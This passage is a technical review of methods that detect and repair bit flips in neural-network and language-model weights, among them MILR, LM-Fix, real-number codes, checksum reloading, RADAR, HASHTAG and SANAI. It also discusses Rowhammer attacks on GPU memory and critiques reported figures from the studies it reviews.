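With random flips, SECDED protected the digit network up to a BER of 10⁻⁵, and MILR kept its accuracy at about 99% up to 10⁻⁴, apart from an outlier. On a small network for color photographs, the two methods did equally well up to 10⁻⁵. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, MILR kept 80.2% of normal accuracy and SECDED kept 16.9%. Using both methods kept 100% of normal accuracy throughout the tested range, because SECDED repaired most of the single flips and left MILR fewer damaged layers to repair.

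At the highest of those rates, about 130 of the network's 700,000 weights should have had two or more wrong bits. The comparison assumes that SECDED leaves such weights in use without flagging them. A real decoder would flag most of them, and software could then mask or reload them.

In a second test, the researchers flipped all 32 bits of randomly chosen weights, which SECDED cannot repair. MILR restored the digit network to 99.9% of its original accuracy with up to 5 in every 10,000 weights inverted, or about 830 in total. These errors are milder than the decryption errors they are meant to simulate, because inverting every bit of 0.01 produces about −440, whereas a scrambled block often contains values above a million.

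The third test replaced all the weights of one layer with random numbers. MILR fully restored the dense layers, including one with 1.6 million weights whose loss had cut the network's accuracy to 10%. It also restored every set of biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) and the first convolutional layer of two of the networks. It could not restore the other convolutional layers.

The storage requirements weaken the case for the method:

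| Network | Plain copy of the weights | SECDED check bits | MILR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6.68 MB | 1.46 MB | 6.81 MB |
| Photographs, small | 2.79 MB | 0.61 MB | 1.51 MB |
| Photographs, large | 9.56 MB | 2.09 MB | 8.50 MB |

The largest layer of the digit network has 6,400 inputs and 256 outputs. Solving for all its weights takes 6,400 runs with 256 outputs each, so it requires as many output values as the layer has weights. Choosing different inputs can't reduce that number, because there must be at least as many known values as unknowns. MILR saves space only where convolutional filters reuse their weights or where it doesn't recover all the weights.

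A plain copy of the digit network would therefore take less space than MILR's data and restore the weights without rounding errors. A checksum of a few bytes can detect errors, which addresses Ponader and colleagues' objection that a copy cannot.

MILR also missed at least one damaged layer in 21.3% of the tests on the digit network, although accuracy still returned to 99.9% because the missed errors were small. A check took 10 to 18 milliseconds, about as long as classifying one image.

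### Solving for a few weights in a language model

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, applied a similar method to language models and gave up the goal of recovering whole layers. Their system can restore up to 50 weights per layer, and its recovery data take 1.9 to 5% as much memory as the model. It works as follows:

1. After each response, but before the user receives it, the model processes a fixed test input of about 200 tokens. The software compares the numbers that leave the last layer with a stored reference.
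2. If they differ, the software clears the cache and repeats the test, in case the error was only there.
3. If the error persists, the software compares the output of every layer with its own reference to find the damaged layers.
4. Wrong entries in a layer's output identify the affected columns of its weight matrix. A second run with the matrix rotated by 90 degrees identifies the rows. The weights where these rows and columns cross are the suspects.
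5. The software solves for the suspects and generates the response again.

The equations treat each weight's bit pattern as an integer. In BF16, for example, 0.5 has the pattern 0011111100000000, which is the integer 16,128. Adding and multiplying integers involves no rounding, so solving the equations recovers the original bits exactly.

The method needs little storage because it can recover only a limited number of weights. Fifty test vectors for a matrix with 4,096 inputs produce 1.2% as many outputs as there are weights, though each output takes more bits than a weight. Recovering fifty weights is more than enough to repair a 32-bit burst, which damages two BF16 weights, or a scrambled encryption block, which damages eight.

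Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the test input revealed more than 94% of single flips and nearly all multiple flips, while slowing the models by 1 to 7.7%. Recovery was over 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. Comparing the raw output numbers catches far more flips than comparing the chosen token would, because most flips don't change which token is chosen. But the test can still miss a flip if rounding removes its effect on the test input, and that flip might matter for another input. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test also misses flips in any expert that the test input does not activate.

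### Weights that satisfy built-in equations

MILR and LM-Fix store the results of their equations separately. *Repair Brain Damage* (Li, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the weights so that they satisfy known equations from the start. The paper calls the result a real-number code because the checks are sums of ordinary numbers rather than bits.

The simplest check makes every column of a weight matrix add up to zero. The matrix below has three outputs and two inputs:

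| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Output 3 | −4 | −1 |

For the input (2, 1), the outputs are 4, 5 and −9, which also add up to zero. This is true for every input, so the hardware can check a layer with one extra sum while the layer is in use.

Suppose a fault changes the 3 to 8. The outputs become 4, 15 and −9, which sum to 10 instead of zero. The first column now adds up to 5, so it contains an error of 5, but the sum doesn't show which row is wrong. A second type of check finds the row by multiplying the entries in the first column by 1, 2 and 3 and those in the second by 3, 1 and 0, then adding the results. The total is zero for the original matrix and 10 for the damaged one. An error of 5 adds 10 to the total only if its multiplier is 2, so the wrong weight is in the second row.

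If the outputs fail the check but the columns still add up to zero, the memory is fine and the arithmetic went wrong. The paper gives a formula for correcting both kinds of error:

corrected output = y − Ex − e, where e = y − H̃x

Here y is the faulty output, x the input, H̃ the damaged matrix, E the memory error and e the arithmetic error. Substituting the second equation into the first gives (H̃ − E)x, which is the layer recomputed with repaired weights. The code therefore detects the arithmetic error, and recomputation corrects it.

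When many weights are wrong, several sets of errors could explain the failed checks. Li and colleagues choose the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Linear programming, a standard method, can find this set, which tends to leave most weights unchanged. The approach assumes that only a small share of the weights are wrong. Each wrong weight can have any number of wrong bits, so a burst of flips that overwhelms a memory code may still affect only a small share of the weights.

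A Reed-Solomon code needs two check symbols for each symbol it repairs. By the same reasoning, a real-number code needs at least two equations for each weight it is guaranteed to repair. If the number of equations grows with the layer's size, so does the number of errors the code can correct.

Li and colleagues first trained their networks normally and then moved the weights to the nearest values that satisfied the equations. In one test, they protected the 5,120 weights in the last layer of an image classifier. They added random errors with a typical size of 2 and averaged the results of 100 trials. Accuracy stayed stable with up to 210 wrong weights, or 4% of the layer.

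In a digit-recognition network, the code protected a layer with 200,704 weights, again with no noticeable loss up to 210 errors. (The error count is uncertain. The paper describes 5 to 30 errors in each of 56 groups, which would be 280 to 1,680 in total, but it gives the range as 70 to 420.)

The method adds no weights, but it restricts the values the existing ones can take. In the image classifier, 1,012 equations constrained 5,120 weights, so about a fifth of the layer's degrees of freedom went to redundancy. The classifier evidently didn't need them all, but a heavily compressed language model might have fewer to spare, just as it has fewer spare bits for hidden parity.

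Number formats cause another problem. After the adjusted weights are rounded to BF16 or INT8, the sums are no longer exactly zero, so the hardware must ignore small deviations, including those caused by real errors. If one weight in a column becomes 10³⁷, floating-point addition loses every other weight in the sum, and infinity or NaN makes the equation useless. Software would first have to replace such values with zero and treat them as unknown.

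The repair is also slow for large layers. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million possible errors to solve for, and 500 general equations over it would need 8.4 billion multipliers. Splitting the matrix into small groups, as in the digit test, makes the problem manageable. Li and colleagues list a more efficient repair as future work.

### Reloading weights from a clean copy

A much simpler alternative to all of these methods is to reload damaged weights from a clean copy. Weights don't change during inference, and the operator normally has the file they came from. Software can compute a checksum of the weights in memory, compare it with the original's, and reload anything that differs, which restores the exact original bits.

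*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained by computers in many locations, describes such a check at loading time. Each computer that runs the model downloads the weights in pieces, assembles them and computes a SHA-256 checksum, a 256-bit fingerprint of the file. If the checksum differs from the one the training computers published, the computer discards the copy and tries the next version of the model.

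That check protects against damage in transit but can't detect a bit that flips afterwards. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this limitation as the reason for embedding keyed checks in the weights, activations and key-value caches of low-precision language models. Repeating an ordinary checksum at intervals would be enough to detect accidental errors.

The checksums take little storage. A model with eight billion BF16 weights fills 16 gigabytes, and one 32-bit checksum per megabyte adds about 64 kilobytes. A standard 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects every error confined to 32 consecutive bits and misses only about one in four billion random errors that span more than that.

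Correcting the same burst inside a 32-byte block takes at least 64 check bits for every 256 data bits. The checksum can be much smaller because it only has to detect the error, and the repair uses the existing copy on disk.

Scanning also takes little time on a GPU. An H100 reads memory at roughly 3 terabytes per second, so it can read 16 gigabytes in about 5 milliseconds. Generating one token for a single user also requires reading nearly all the weights, so one scan every thousand tokens would add about 0.1% to memory traffic, and computing the checksums would take some additional time.

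Reloading the full model from a solid-state drive at 5 gigabytes per second takes about three seconds, but transferring a replacement for one damaged megabyte takes well under a millisecond. LM-Fix is a hundred times faster than reloading the entire model, but its advantage would be much smaller, or disappear, against a system that reloads only the damaged piece. Solving for weights still makes sense on a device that has to fetch its model over a slow network and has no room for a local copy.

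### Checking weights during inference

Two earlier schemes detect bit flips as part of inference. Both were designed to counter deliberate attacks and were tested on flips chosen to do the most harm.

RADAR, which Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed for INT8 weights, checks each group of weights as the processor fetches it from DRAM. A wrong weight therefore does not have to wait for the next scan. The hardware adds up the weights in a group to get a sum M and derives a two-bit signature:

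S₁ = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

S₂ = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

The scheme compares S₁ and S₂ with a reference copy in on-chip memory. A flip in the top bit of a weight changes the group's sum M by 128, which always changes S₁. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S₂ but not S₁. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and go undetected, so the scheme reverses the sign of some weights before adding them and forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

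Lower bits get much weaker protection. A flip in bit 6 changes M by 64 and alters S₁ only about half the time. A flip in bit 0 alters it less than 1% of the time.

RADAR sets a damaged group of weights to zero, because waiting for a clean copy would interrupt the computation. On ResNet-18, ten chosen bit flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. RADAR detected about 96% of the flips, and zeroing the affected groups restored accuracy to 66.3% with 128 weights per group and 60.7% with 512. The paper's abstract gives a figure above 69%, which these measurements don't support. Reloading the groups from a clean copy would have exactly reversed every detected flip.

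The signatures for groups of 512 took 5.6 kilobytes, and the checks slowed inference by 1.8% on a simulated low-power processor. A 13-bit CRC for each group took 36.4 kilobytes and slowed inference by about 10%. A full checksum on every read therefore adds noticeable overhead on a small device, unlike an occasional scan.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, check fewer layers and reload the model if a check fails. For each chosen layer, the software stores an 8-bit Pearson hash. It starts with a table T that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, and it updates the hash h for each weight x:

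new h = T(h ⊕ x)

The symbol ⊕ means that each 1 bit in x inverts the corresponding bit of h. Because T never maps two numbers to the same result, changing one weight always changes the final hash, no matter how many of the weight's bits are wrong. If several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that their effects cancel and leave the hash the same.

In tests on six image classifiers, the system detected every attack with no false alarms while checking between one and five layers per network. That result depends on the attacks hitting the layers that a sensitivity analysis had selected, whereas accidental flips can land anywhere. In MobileNet-V2, where five of 53 layers had hashes, most accidental errors would fall outside the checked layers. Covering all the layers would fix this, but each check would take longer.

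### When reloading is late, fails or has no source

Between periodic checks, the model can use wrong weights. With a check every ten minutes, a new error affects the output for five minutes on average. Users may not notice, because many errors leave the text fluent. A system that cannot tolerate this delay has to check before releasing each result, as LM-Fix does, or while reading each weight, as RADAR does.

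The memory's own code can shorten the delay. On GPUs with 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, SECDED flags about 99.6% of large random errors when the data is read, but the 72-bit code in server memory flags only about 71%. If the hardware reports the address and lets the program continue, the program could reload just that region instead of restarting. The checksum would still have to catch the errors that the code fails to flag. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, note that GPUs with GDDR memory, a cheaper type than HBM, commonly have error correction switched off by default, which leaves them without this early warning.

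Writing the correct value back does not repair a broken memory cell. Field data from DDR4 suggest that most memory faults are intermittent or permanent, so a weight may go bad again in the same place, whether it was reloaded from a clean copy or recovered in software by solving equations. The system has to move the weight to healthy memory and retire the old location.

The copy must also be correct, and a checksum won't reveal damage that occurred before it was computed. Many programs quantize or rearrange the weights when they load them, so the copy may not match the layout in memory. Reloading one damaged piece then requires repeating that conversion or keeping a second file in the converted form.

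Recovery is harder during training because the weights change at every step. The latest checkpoint is clean but out of date, so a run restored from it has to repeat every step since it was saved. If another group of GPUs holds an identical copy of the current weights, it can supply the correct values immediately, unless the error has already spread to it through the shared updates.

Activations have no copy on disk, but software can often recompute them. The key-value cache is the most important case because it can last so long. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, stores the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. Requests that begin with the same text share one physical copy of its blocks. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in such blocks for Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Flips in 13 of the 16 BF16 bit positions often changed the output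 but almost never made it incoherent. In a longer test on two models, the damage did not fade over 100 successive requests because nothing replaced the bad block.

Full blocks never change in normal use, so a checksum works for them as it does for weights. Yamamoto and Matsuura compute one for each shared block and verify it when vLLM schedules a batch of requests. If the check fails, vLLM drops the block and recomputes it from the original text. The check detects any single-bit error, limits the damage to one batch and adds negligible delay.

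Errors in the weights can carry over into a recomputed block, so the weights need their own check first. The checksum also misses any error that occurs before the block is complete, because it is then computed from values that are already wrong. Activations that exist only briefly within a layer are gone before a periodic scan could reach them. The options for these are to check each layer's output, for example with the zero sum in a real-number code, or to limit the size of the values.

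## Errors chosen by an attacker, and codes that depend on a secret key

The failure rates so far assume that faults strike regardless of what the memory holds, so they mean little against an attacker who can choose which bits flip. Two random flips in a model with two billion SECDED codewords have a one-in-two-billion chance of landing in the same codeword, but an attacker can put both there and exceed the number of errors the code can correct. In general, t + 1 flips in one codeword are enough to defeat a code that corrects t errors. The attacker can also pick the codeword whose weights would do the most damage if changed.

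### Rowhammer and memory with error correction

Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM in which very frequent access to one row of cells disturbs the charge in neighboring rows and flips bits there. It can let a program change data it has no permission to write.

In 2025, *GPUHammer*, by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, reported the first such flips in GPU memory. In response, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The advice was reasonable at the time, because the attack produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte. If those flips land at random among the gigabyte's 67 million 16-byte words, the chance that any two share a word is about 1 in 560,000.

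Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off. They tested four banks of memory on each card and counted the 16-byte words that contained two flips, which SECDED cannot repair. The last column below shows the calculated number of such words if the same number of flips landed at random.

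| Card | Flips per bank | Words with two flips | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 13 | 10 |
| RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 15 | 10 |
| RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 306 | 265 |
| RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 53 | 49 |

The measured counts of double flips are close to what chance would produce, so an attacker would not have needed to aim for most of them. Double flips grow with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that makes flips a thousand times as common makes double flips a million times as common. Two words on the A5000 contained three flips.

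Lin and colleagues could switch on error correction only on the A6000, because a cloud provider controlled the other cards. In four banks, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour, and one silent corruption. Meta's H100 GPUs, which use a different kind of memory, averaged one uncorrectable error per GPU every 34 years in normal operation. The rate under attack was roughly 300,000 times higher.

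Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. It also used up one of the eight spare rows that each bank keeps for repairs. Eight are plenty for natural faults, but within 18 hours the attack had caused a ninth error in one bank, which had no spare row left to repair it.

Programs could keep running and reading the wrong data for up to 10 milliseconds after the GPU detected an uncorrectable error. Lin and colleagues showed that either this delay or a silent error could let an attacker take control of the host computer.

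They infer from the pattern of repairs that these cards protect each 16 bytes with eight check bits. A SECDED code needs nine check bits for 128 data bits, so the actual design must differ or let some double errors through. If they are right, the decoder accepts at least 137 of 256 syndromes and would miss more than half of all large random errors, compared with 0.4% for SECDED with 16 check bits over 32 bytes.

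The attack produced no flips on the GPUs with High Bandwidth Memory that the team tested, nor on newer cards with the same GDDR6 memory, so the results are not evidence that the data-center GPUs that run the largest models are vulnerable. NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, warned its members that a driver update does not fully fix a hardware problem. It told them to check that error correction is on and that the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, is enforcing those limits.

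### How strong does a code need to be?

Simulated attacks often let the attacker flip any bit. *Rotated Robustness* points out that Rowhammer can cause only "a sparse and spatially constrained set of flips". The new results weaken the claim that the flips are sparse, but their locations are still constrained. Even on the A5000, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped, and an attacker can use only the weak cells that a chip happens to have.

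This limits how strong a code has to be. The A5000 had 306 words with two flips but only two words with three. If flips fall almost at random, the chance that any word in those four banks contains five flips is about one in a million, so a code that corrects four errors would almost always be enough. The risk is somewhat higher than that, because we would expect only 0.5 words with three flips by chance, not two, and because an attacker can try many chips. A BCH code that corrects four errors in 128 data bits needs 32 check bits, four times as many as these cards appear to have.

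*Rotated Robustness* reduces the harm from chosen flips without using a code. The weight rotation described above as a defense against random errors also makes a known attack harder. Suppose an attacker knows one weight bit whose flip ruins the original model. Making the same change in the rotated model means changing many weights slightly, which took thousands of bit flips even for an attacker who knew the rotation.

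An attacker could instead look for new weak points in the rotated model. The researchers tested this with progressive bit search, a published method that searches for the most damaging flips, and allowed up to 100 flips. As in the tests with random errors, only the weights of linear layers could change. On all eight language models, rotation withstood at least as many flips as any competing defense before perplexity passed 100.

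### SANAI: a stronger code with a secret layout

*SANAI* obtains a much stronger code without extra memory by storing the check bits inside the weights, as several earlier schemes do. It differs from them in using a secret key to decide which weights share a codeword and to disguise the check bits. For a language model with INT8 weights, it works as follows:

1. Software ranks the layers by how fragile they are and selects the most fragile ones until they hold a chosen share of the weights. For image classifiers, it flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. For language models under attack, it estimates the damage from gradients, which describe how the model's error responds to each weight.
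2. It shuffles the weights in each protected layer, in an order that depends on the key, and divides them into groups of 12.
3. It takes the top four bits of each weight, which gives 48 data bits per group, and computes check bits with a BCH code that corrects 12 errors.
4. It disguises the check bits with the key and writes them into the low bits of weights in tolerant layers.
5. When it reads the model, it uses the key to recover the check bits and the groups. It then corrects the top four bits of each protected weight and leaves the other four as they are.

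The paper's scheme stores 88 check bits with each group of 48 data bits, for a total of 136, although the underlying code is only 127 bits long. This is probably because the software allocates seven check bits for each of 12 errors, or 84, and rounds up to whole bytes.

The method for hiding the check bits comes from digital watermarking. In its simplest form, the software uses the key to generate a random-looking bit z for each carrier weight, then replaces the weight's last bit with the XOR of the check bit and z. Suppose the check bit is 1, z is 1 and the carrier weight is 37, or 00100101. Since 1 ⊕ 1 is 0, the last bit becomes 0 and the weight becomes 36. The decoder XORs that 0 with z to recover the 1. With a wrong key, z is wrong half the time, so the recovered check bits are random.

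A wrong key makes the decoder harmful. ResNet-18 scored 94.7% on small photographs at a BER of 3% with the right key and 44.6% with a wrong one. On ImageNet, decoding with a wrong key lowered the network's accuracy from 76.1% to 67.3% even when no bits had flipped.

This does little to prevent copying, though the paper presents it as a light form of copy protection. The data bits are stored in plain form, so anyone who copies undamaged weights can run the model without a decoder. The key is needed only when the weights have errors, and someone with the original file can correct those by reloading it.

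Further training could also overwrite the hidden bits. In two small image classifiers, none of these bits changed during ten passes over the training data at ordinary learning rates, but 0.003 to 0.004% changed at a much higher learning rate.

### The survival condition, and a wrong number

If each of the n bits in a codeword is wrong with probability p, the codeword contains np errors on average. A code that corrects t errors usually succeeds while np is below t, which gives the survival condition

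p < t/n

For t = 12 and n = 127, the limit is a BER of 9.4%. *SANAI* argues that this fraction, t/n, matters more than t alone, and compares codes on ResNet-50 to support this. At a BER of 12%, accuracy was 77.3% with a code that corrects 12 errors in 127 bits and 75.7% with one that corrects 20 errors in 255 bits. The difference is small but in the predicted direction. A code that corrects only four errors in 127 bits had already failed at a BER of 6%.

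The condition does not measure how reliable the code is. The paper also gives an upper limit on the chance of failure, exp[−2n(t/n − p)²], and calls survival "exponentially reliable" below the threshold. This limit is weak at this codeword length. At a BER of 6%, it guarantees only that the chance of failure is below 74%.

The exact probability is the chance of more than t errors:

P(failure) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t + 1 to n

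Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The paper assumes that the layers holding the check bits stay intact, so it states that each codeword exposes 48 bits to errors. It gives a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at a BER of 3% and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ at 6%. The two figures can't both be right for the same codeword, since doubling the error rate cannot make failure less likely. Calculating the probability for 48 and for 127 exposed bits shows what probably happened.

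| BER | Printed in the paper | 48 exposed bits | 127 exposed bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2% |
| 12% | not given | 0.35% | 77% |
| 20% | 15% | 15% | 99.9% |

The 3% figure appears to come from a calculation with about 127 exposed bits, and the other two from one with 48. With 48 bits, the 3% figure would be about 100,000 times smaller than the one printed, so the mistake makes the scheme look worse than it is under the paper's assumption.

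The survival condition also depends on the number of exposed bits. With only 48 bits at risk, the limit is 12/48, or 25%, instead of 9.4%. The higher limit fits the measurements much better. ResNet-18 has about 135,000 codewords when 19.3% of its weights are protected. The expected number of codeword failures is about 0.5 at a BER of 6% and about 470 at 12%. Accuracy at those rates was 94.5% and 93.1%, close to the normal 95.1%. At 20%, about 20,000 codewords should fail, and accuracy fell to 44%.

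### Why 48% is not always the ceiling

The check bits have to fit into the unprotected part of the model. Suppose the scheme protects a share ρ of the weights and covers the top K bits of each. With 88 check bits for every 48 data bits, each protected weight needs 88K/48 hidden bits. If each of the remaining weights can hold B bits, everything fits as long as

ρ × 88K/48 ≤ (1 − ρ) × B

which gives a maximum of

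ρ = B/(B + 88K/48)

*SANAI* uses B = 5 and gives a ceiling of about 48%. That is correct for K = 3, but the ceiling is 41% for K = 4, which the language-model tests used, and 35% for K = 5. Some tests exceeded these limits by putting the remaining check bits in the low bits of the protected layers, where they are exposed to the same errors as the data.

With K = 4 and 40% of the model protected, the formula requires hiding an average of 4.9 bits in each unprotected eight-bit weight. This leaves little more than the weight's top three bits intact and changes its value by a root-mean-square average of about nine quantization steps, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary rounding.

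The paper nevertheless reports the same perplexity for protected and unprotected language models when there are no errors (7.72 for Qwen2.5-7B, for example). Simple rounding of most weights to three bits would normally degrade a language model noticeably, so this result needs an independent check.

### Scattering the flips

A strong code can still fail if an attacker concentrates flips in one group of weights. Sensitive weights are often close together, so if a codeword covers neighboring weights, even an attacker who knows nothing about the code may flip more bits in that codeword than the code can correct.

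With a secret permutation, each flip lands in an unpredictable codeword. The problem then resembles throwing F balls at random into M bins. *SANAI* proves that the fullest bin contains on average no more than a constant multiple of

F/M + log M / log log M

The constant is not specified, so the formula cannot guarantee that the codeword with the most flips stays within a limit such as four errors. It is more useful to estimate the expected number of codewords with more than t flips, which is roughly C(F, t + 1)/Mᵗ when the number of flips F is well below the number of codewords M.

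If data is stored in 1,000 codewords and the code corrects up to four errors in each, an attacker who knows which bits belong to which codeword can overload one with five flips. If that layout is secret, ten flips have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of overloading at least one codeword. The chance rises to 6% at 400 flips and 50% at about 680.

Small layers benefit less because the method, as the paper describes it, shuffles weights only within each layer. The first layer of the ResNet-18 used for small photographs has 1,728 weights, which form only 72 codewords of 24 weights each. If 100 flips were scattered over them, about one codeword would be overloaded on average.

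The main test used progressive bit search to choose 500 flips in each network. Each codeword covered the top four bits of 24 weights, and the code could correct four errors per codeword. It protected about 10% of each model. The researchers applied the same flips to codewords made of adjacent weights and to codewords made of weights scattered by the key.

| Network and images | Overloaded codewords, adjacent | Overloaded codewords, keyed | Accuracy, adjacent | Accuracy, keyed |
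|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22 | 0 | 10.1% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 0 | 35.0% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26 | 0 | 1.2% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 49 | 0 | 0.9% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 14 | 0 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9 | 5 | 1.7% | 81.9% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. When each codeword covered adjacent weights, the codewords with the most flips had 10 to 15. Using scattered weights for each codeword reduced that to two or three, which the code could correct.

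Two details in these results look like errors. In the four CIFAR tests, accuracy with adjacent codewords equals accuracy with no protection to two decimal places. That is unlikely, because the code should still have corrected every codeword with four or fewer flips, so the column may repeat the unprotected measurements. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the paper reports five overloaded codewords after scattering but also that no codeword held more than two flips, which can't both be true. Neither problem changes the conclusion about scattering, because the drop in overloaded codewords elsewhere is large enough to support it.

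ResNet-18 on ImageNet failed instead because enough of the flips hit the 90% of the model that had no protection, even though the code corrected every protected codeword. With scattering, the network scored 75.4% at 100 flips, 50.6% at 250 and almost nothing at 500. Without scattering, it scored 46.0% at 100 flips. The paper recommends protecting more of the network but does not report results for this attack with more of it protected.

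Compact networks also did poorly. Even with the code that corrects 12 errors, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 64% for MobileNet-V2 and to 10% for EfficientNet-B0, which is no better than guessing. All or nearly all of the protected codewords had no more errors than the code could correct, so the damage again came mainly from unprotected weights.

### Language models and sign-bit attacks

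If an attacker flips only sign bits, a common type of attack, the language-model version can repair any number of flips in the protected layers as long as the check bits are intact. This guarantee does not depend on the key. Each codeword covers 12 weights and can correct up to 12 errors. Each weight has only one sign bit, so these flips cause at most 12 errors per codeword.

The tests with AttentionBreaker, a published attack on sign bits, are consistent with this. Ten flips lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 71.0% to 27.0% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and raised its perplexity from 10.9 to about 65,000. *SANAI* restored the exact original weights. It also did so after a 1,174,405-flip attack that the researchers had adapted to the defense.

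The guarantee applies only if the ranking selects the layers the attacker targets. All ten flips on the Llama model hit one layer. The score stayed at 27.0% with 10% or 20% of the model protected, because that layer was left out. With 30% protected, the layer was included and the model recovered completely. On Qwen2-0.5B, a ranking by weight size missed all ten attacked bits even with 40% of the model protected, while a ranking based on gradients covered all ten with only 10% protected.

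SilentStriker, another published attack, keeps the model's text fluent while making its answers worse. Its 160 flips lowered the same Llama model's MMLU score from 70.0% to 37.0%, and the code restored it to 70.0%. In this test, the code protected 60% of the weights, well above the 41% ceiling.

Results were less consistent under random errors. At a BER of 6%, protected Qwen2.5-7B kept its normal perplexity of 7.72, while the unprotected version's perplexity exceeded 60,000. But the protected model's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. The paper attributes this drop to the accuracy tests, which stored some check bits in layers exposed to errors. Small models were more fragile. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 43 to 61 at a BER of 6% and to about 1,900 at 8%.

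### What the secret is worth

An attacker who knows the code can defeat the sign-bit guarantee by flipping two bits in some of the weights. In *SANAI*'s tests on Qwen2-0.5B, 26 flips raised the unprotected model's perplexity to about 12,000. With protection and a known layout of adjacent weights, the paper estimates that the same damage takes roughly 600 errors, or 23 times as many. The nearest measurements are a perplexity of 769 at 260 errors and 37,635 at 650 errors.

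The 23-fold increase therefore comes from the code alone, without any secrecy. When the layout was secret, the attacker could not match the damage within the tested limit. Even with 1,300 errors, no codeword had more than three, and the model kept its normal perplexity.

The paper also tested an attacker who has the key, and reports that each error then does less damage than with adjacent codewords. Its measurements only partly support this, so scattering the codewords helps reliably only while the layout stays secret. At 650 errors, perplexity was 1,170 with a known key and 37,635 with adjacent codewords, but at 1,300 errors it was about 313,000 with a known key and 94,000 with adjacent codewords. On Llama-3.2-1B, scattered codewords with a known key did worse than adjacent ones at every number of errors where the paper gives both results.

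All of these attacks assume that the attacker can put 13 errors in one 48-bit group. About one bit in 75,000 could flip on the RTX A6000 that was measured, and at that density a group would practically never contain 13 weak cells. These tests are therefore more relevant to an attacker who can write to memory directly, for example through compromised software, than to one who uses current Rowhammer techniques.

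*SANAI* also describes a small hardware checker whose design considers this kind of attacker. It stores 14 check bits in the lowest bits of every 16 weights, disguised with a secret stream of bits, and checks them as the processor loads the weights. It detects any single flip and adds 0.41% to the area of a small test accelerator. When it detects an error, it signals the software to correct it, because a hardware corrector would silently miscorrect nearly half of the blocks with too many errors.

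XORing a codeword with secret bits hides its check bits but does not change which combinations of flips escape detection. The paper therefore overstates the protection when it states that an attacker cannot forge the check bits without the secret. Let c be a valid codeword, z the secret bits and e the attacker's flips. Memory holds c ⊕ z ⊕ e, and removing z leaves c ⊕ e. In a linear code, such as a BCH code, this is valid whenever e is itself a codeword, whatever z is. A secret arrangement of the weights would make it hard to choose flips that form a codeword, but the hardware checker uses a fixed arrangement.

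A CRC has the same weakness because it is also linear, so periodic CRC scans do not stop an attacker who can choose many flips. A message authentication code (MAC) avoids this weakness. It computes a short tag from the data and a secret key. Without the key, the attacker cannot predict the tag and so cannot tell which changes would leave it valid. One 128-bit tag per megabyte would take about 256 kilobytes for a model with eight billion BF16 weights.

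Like any periodic checksum, a MAC needs a clean copy for repairs and leaves the model exposed between checks. It also cannot prevent an attacker from forcing repeated reloads.

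## Why the same scheme succeeds in one study and fails in another

Value-Aware Parity Insertion (VAPI) stores a code that corrects two errors in the spare high bits of small INT8 weights. Its results differ widely across three papers. Lee and Yang, who designed it, report that networks with VAPI kept their accuracy at bit error rates (BERs) 122.5 times as high as with Weight Nulling, which sets damaged weights to zero. Ko and colleagues found that it performed about the same as no protection. In a comparison in *SANAI*, networks with VAPI kept an average of 58% of their normal accuracy at a BER of 6%.

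Most of the disagreement comes from the tests:

| Paper | Number format | Models | Data exposed to errors | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Yang | INT8 | Image classifiers | Weights | Probably independent flips |
| Ko and colleagues | BF16 | ResNet-50 and two Llamas | Weights and activations | A mix that damages 1 to 32 bits at a time |
| *SANAI* | INT8 | Four image classifiers on two datasets | Weights | Bursts of unspecified length |

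The first entry under "Faults" is an inference from Lee and Yang's other headline figure. They report a 15.1-fold gain over a hidden one-error code, which is about what independent flips would produce.

### Three fault models

When a study flips bits independently, each stored bit is wrong with the same probability p, and a reader needs only that number to repeat the test.

A burst model needs more numbers. In a common version, memory consists of aligned windows of b bits. A fault strikes each window with probability h and flips each bit inside it with probability q, so

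BER = h × q

Rare faults in long windows can have the same BER as frequent faults in short ones.

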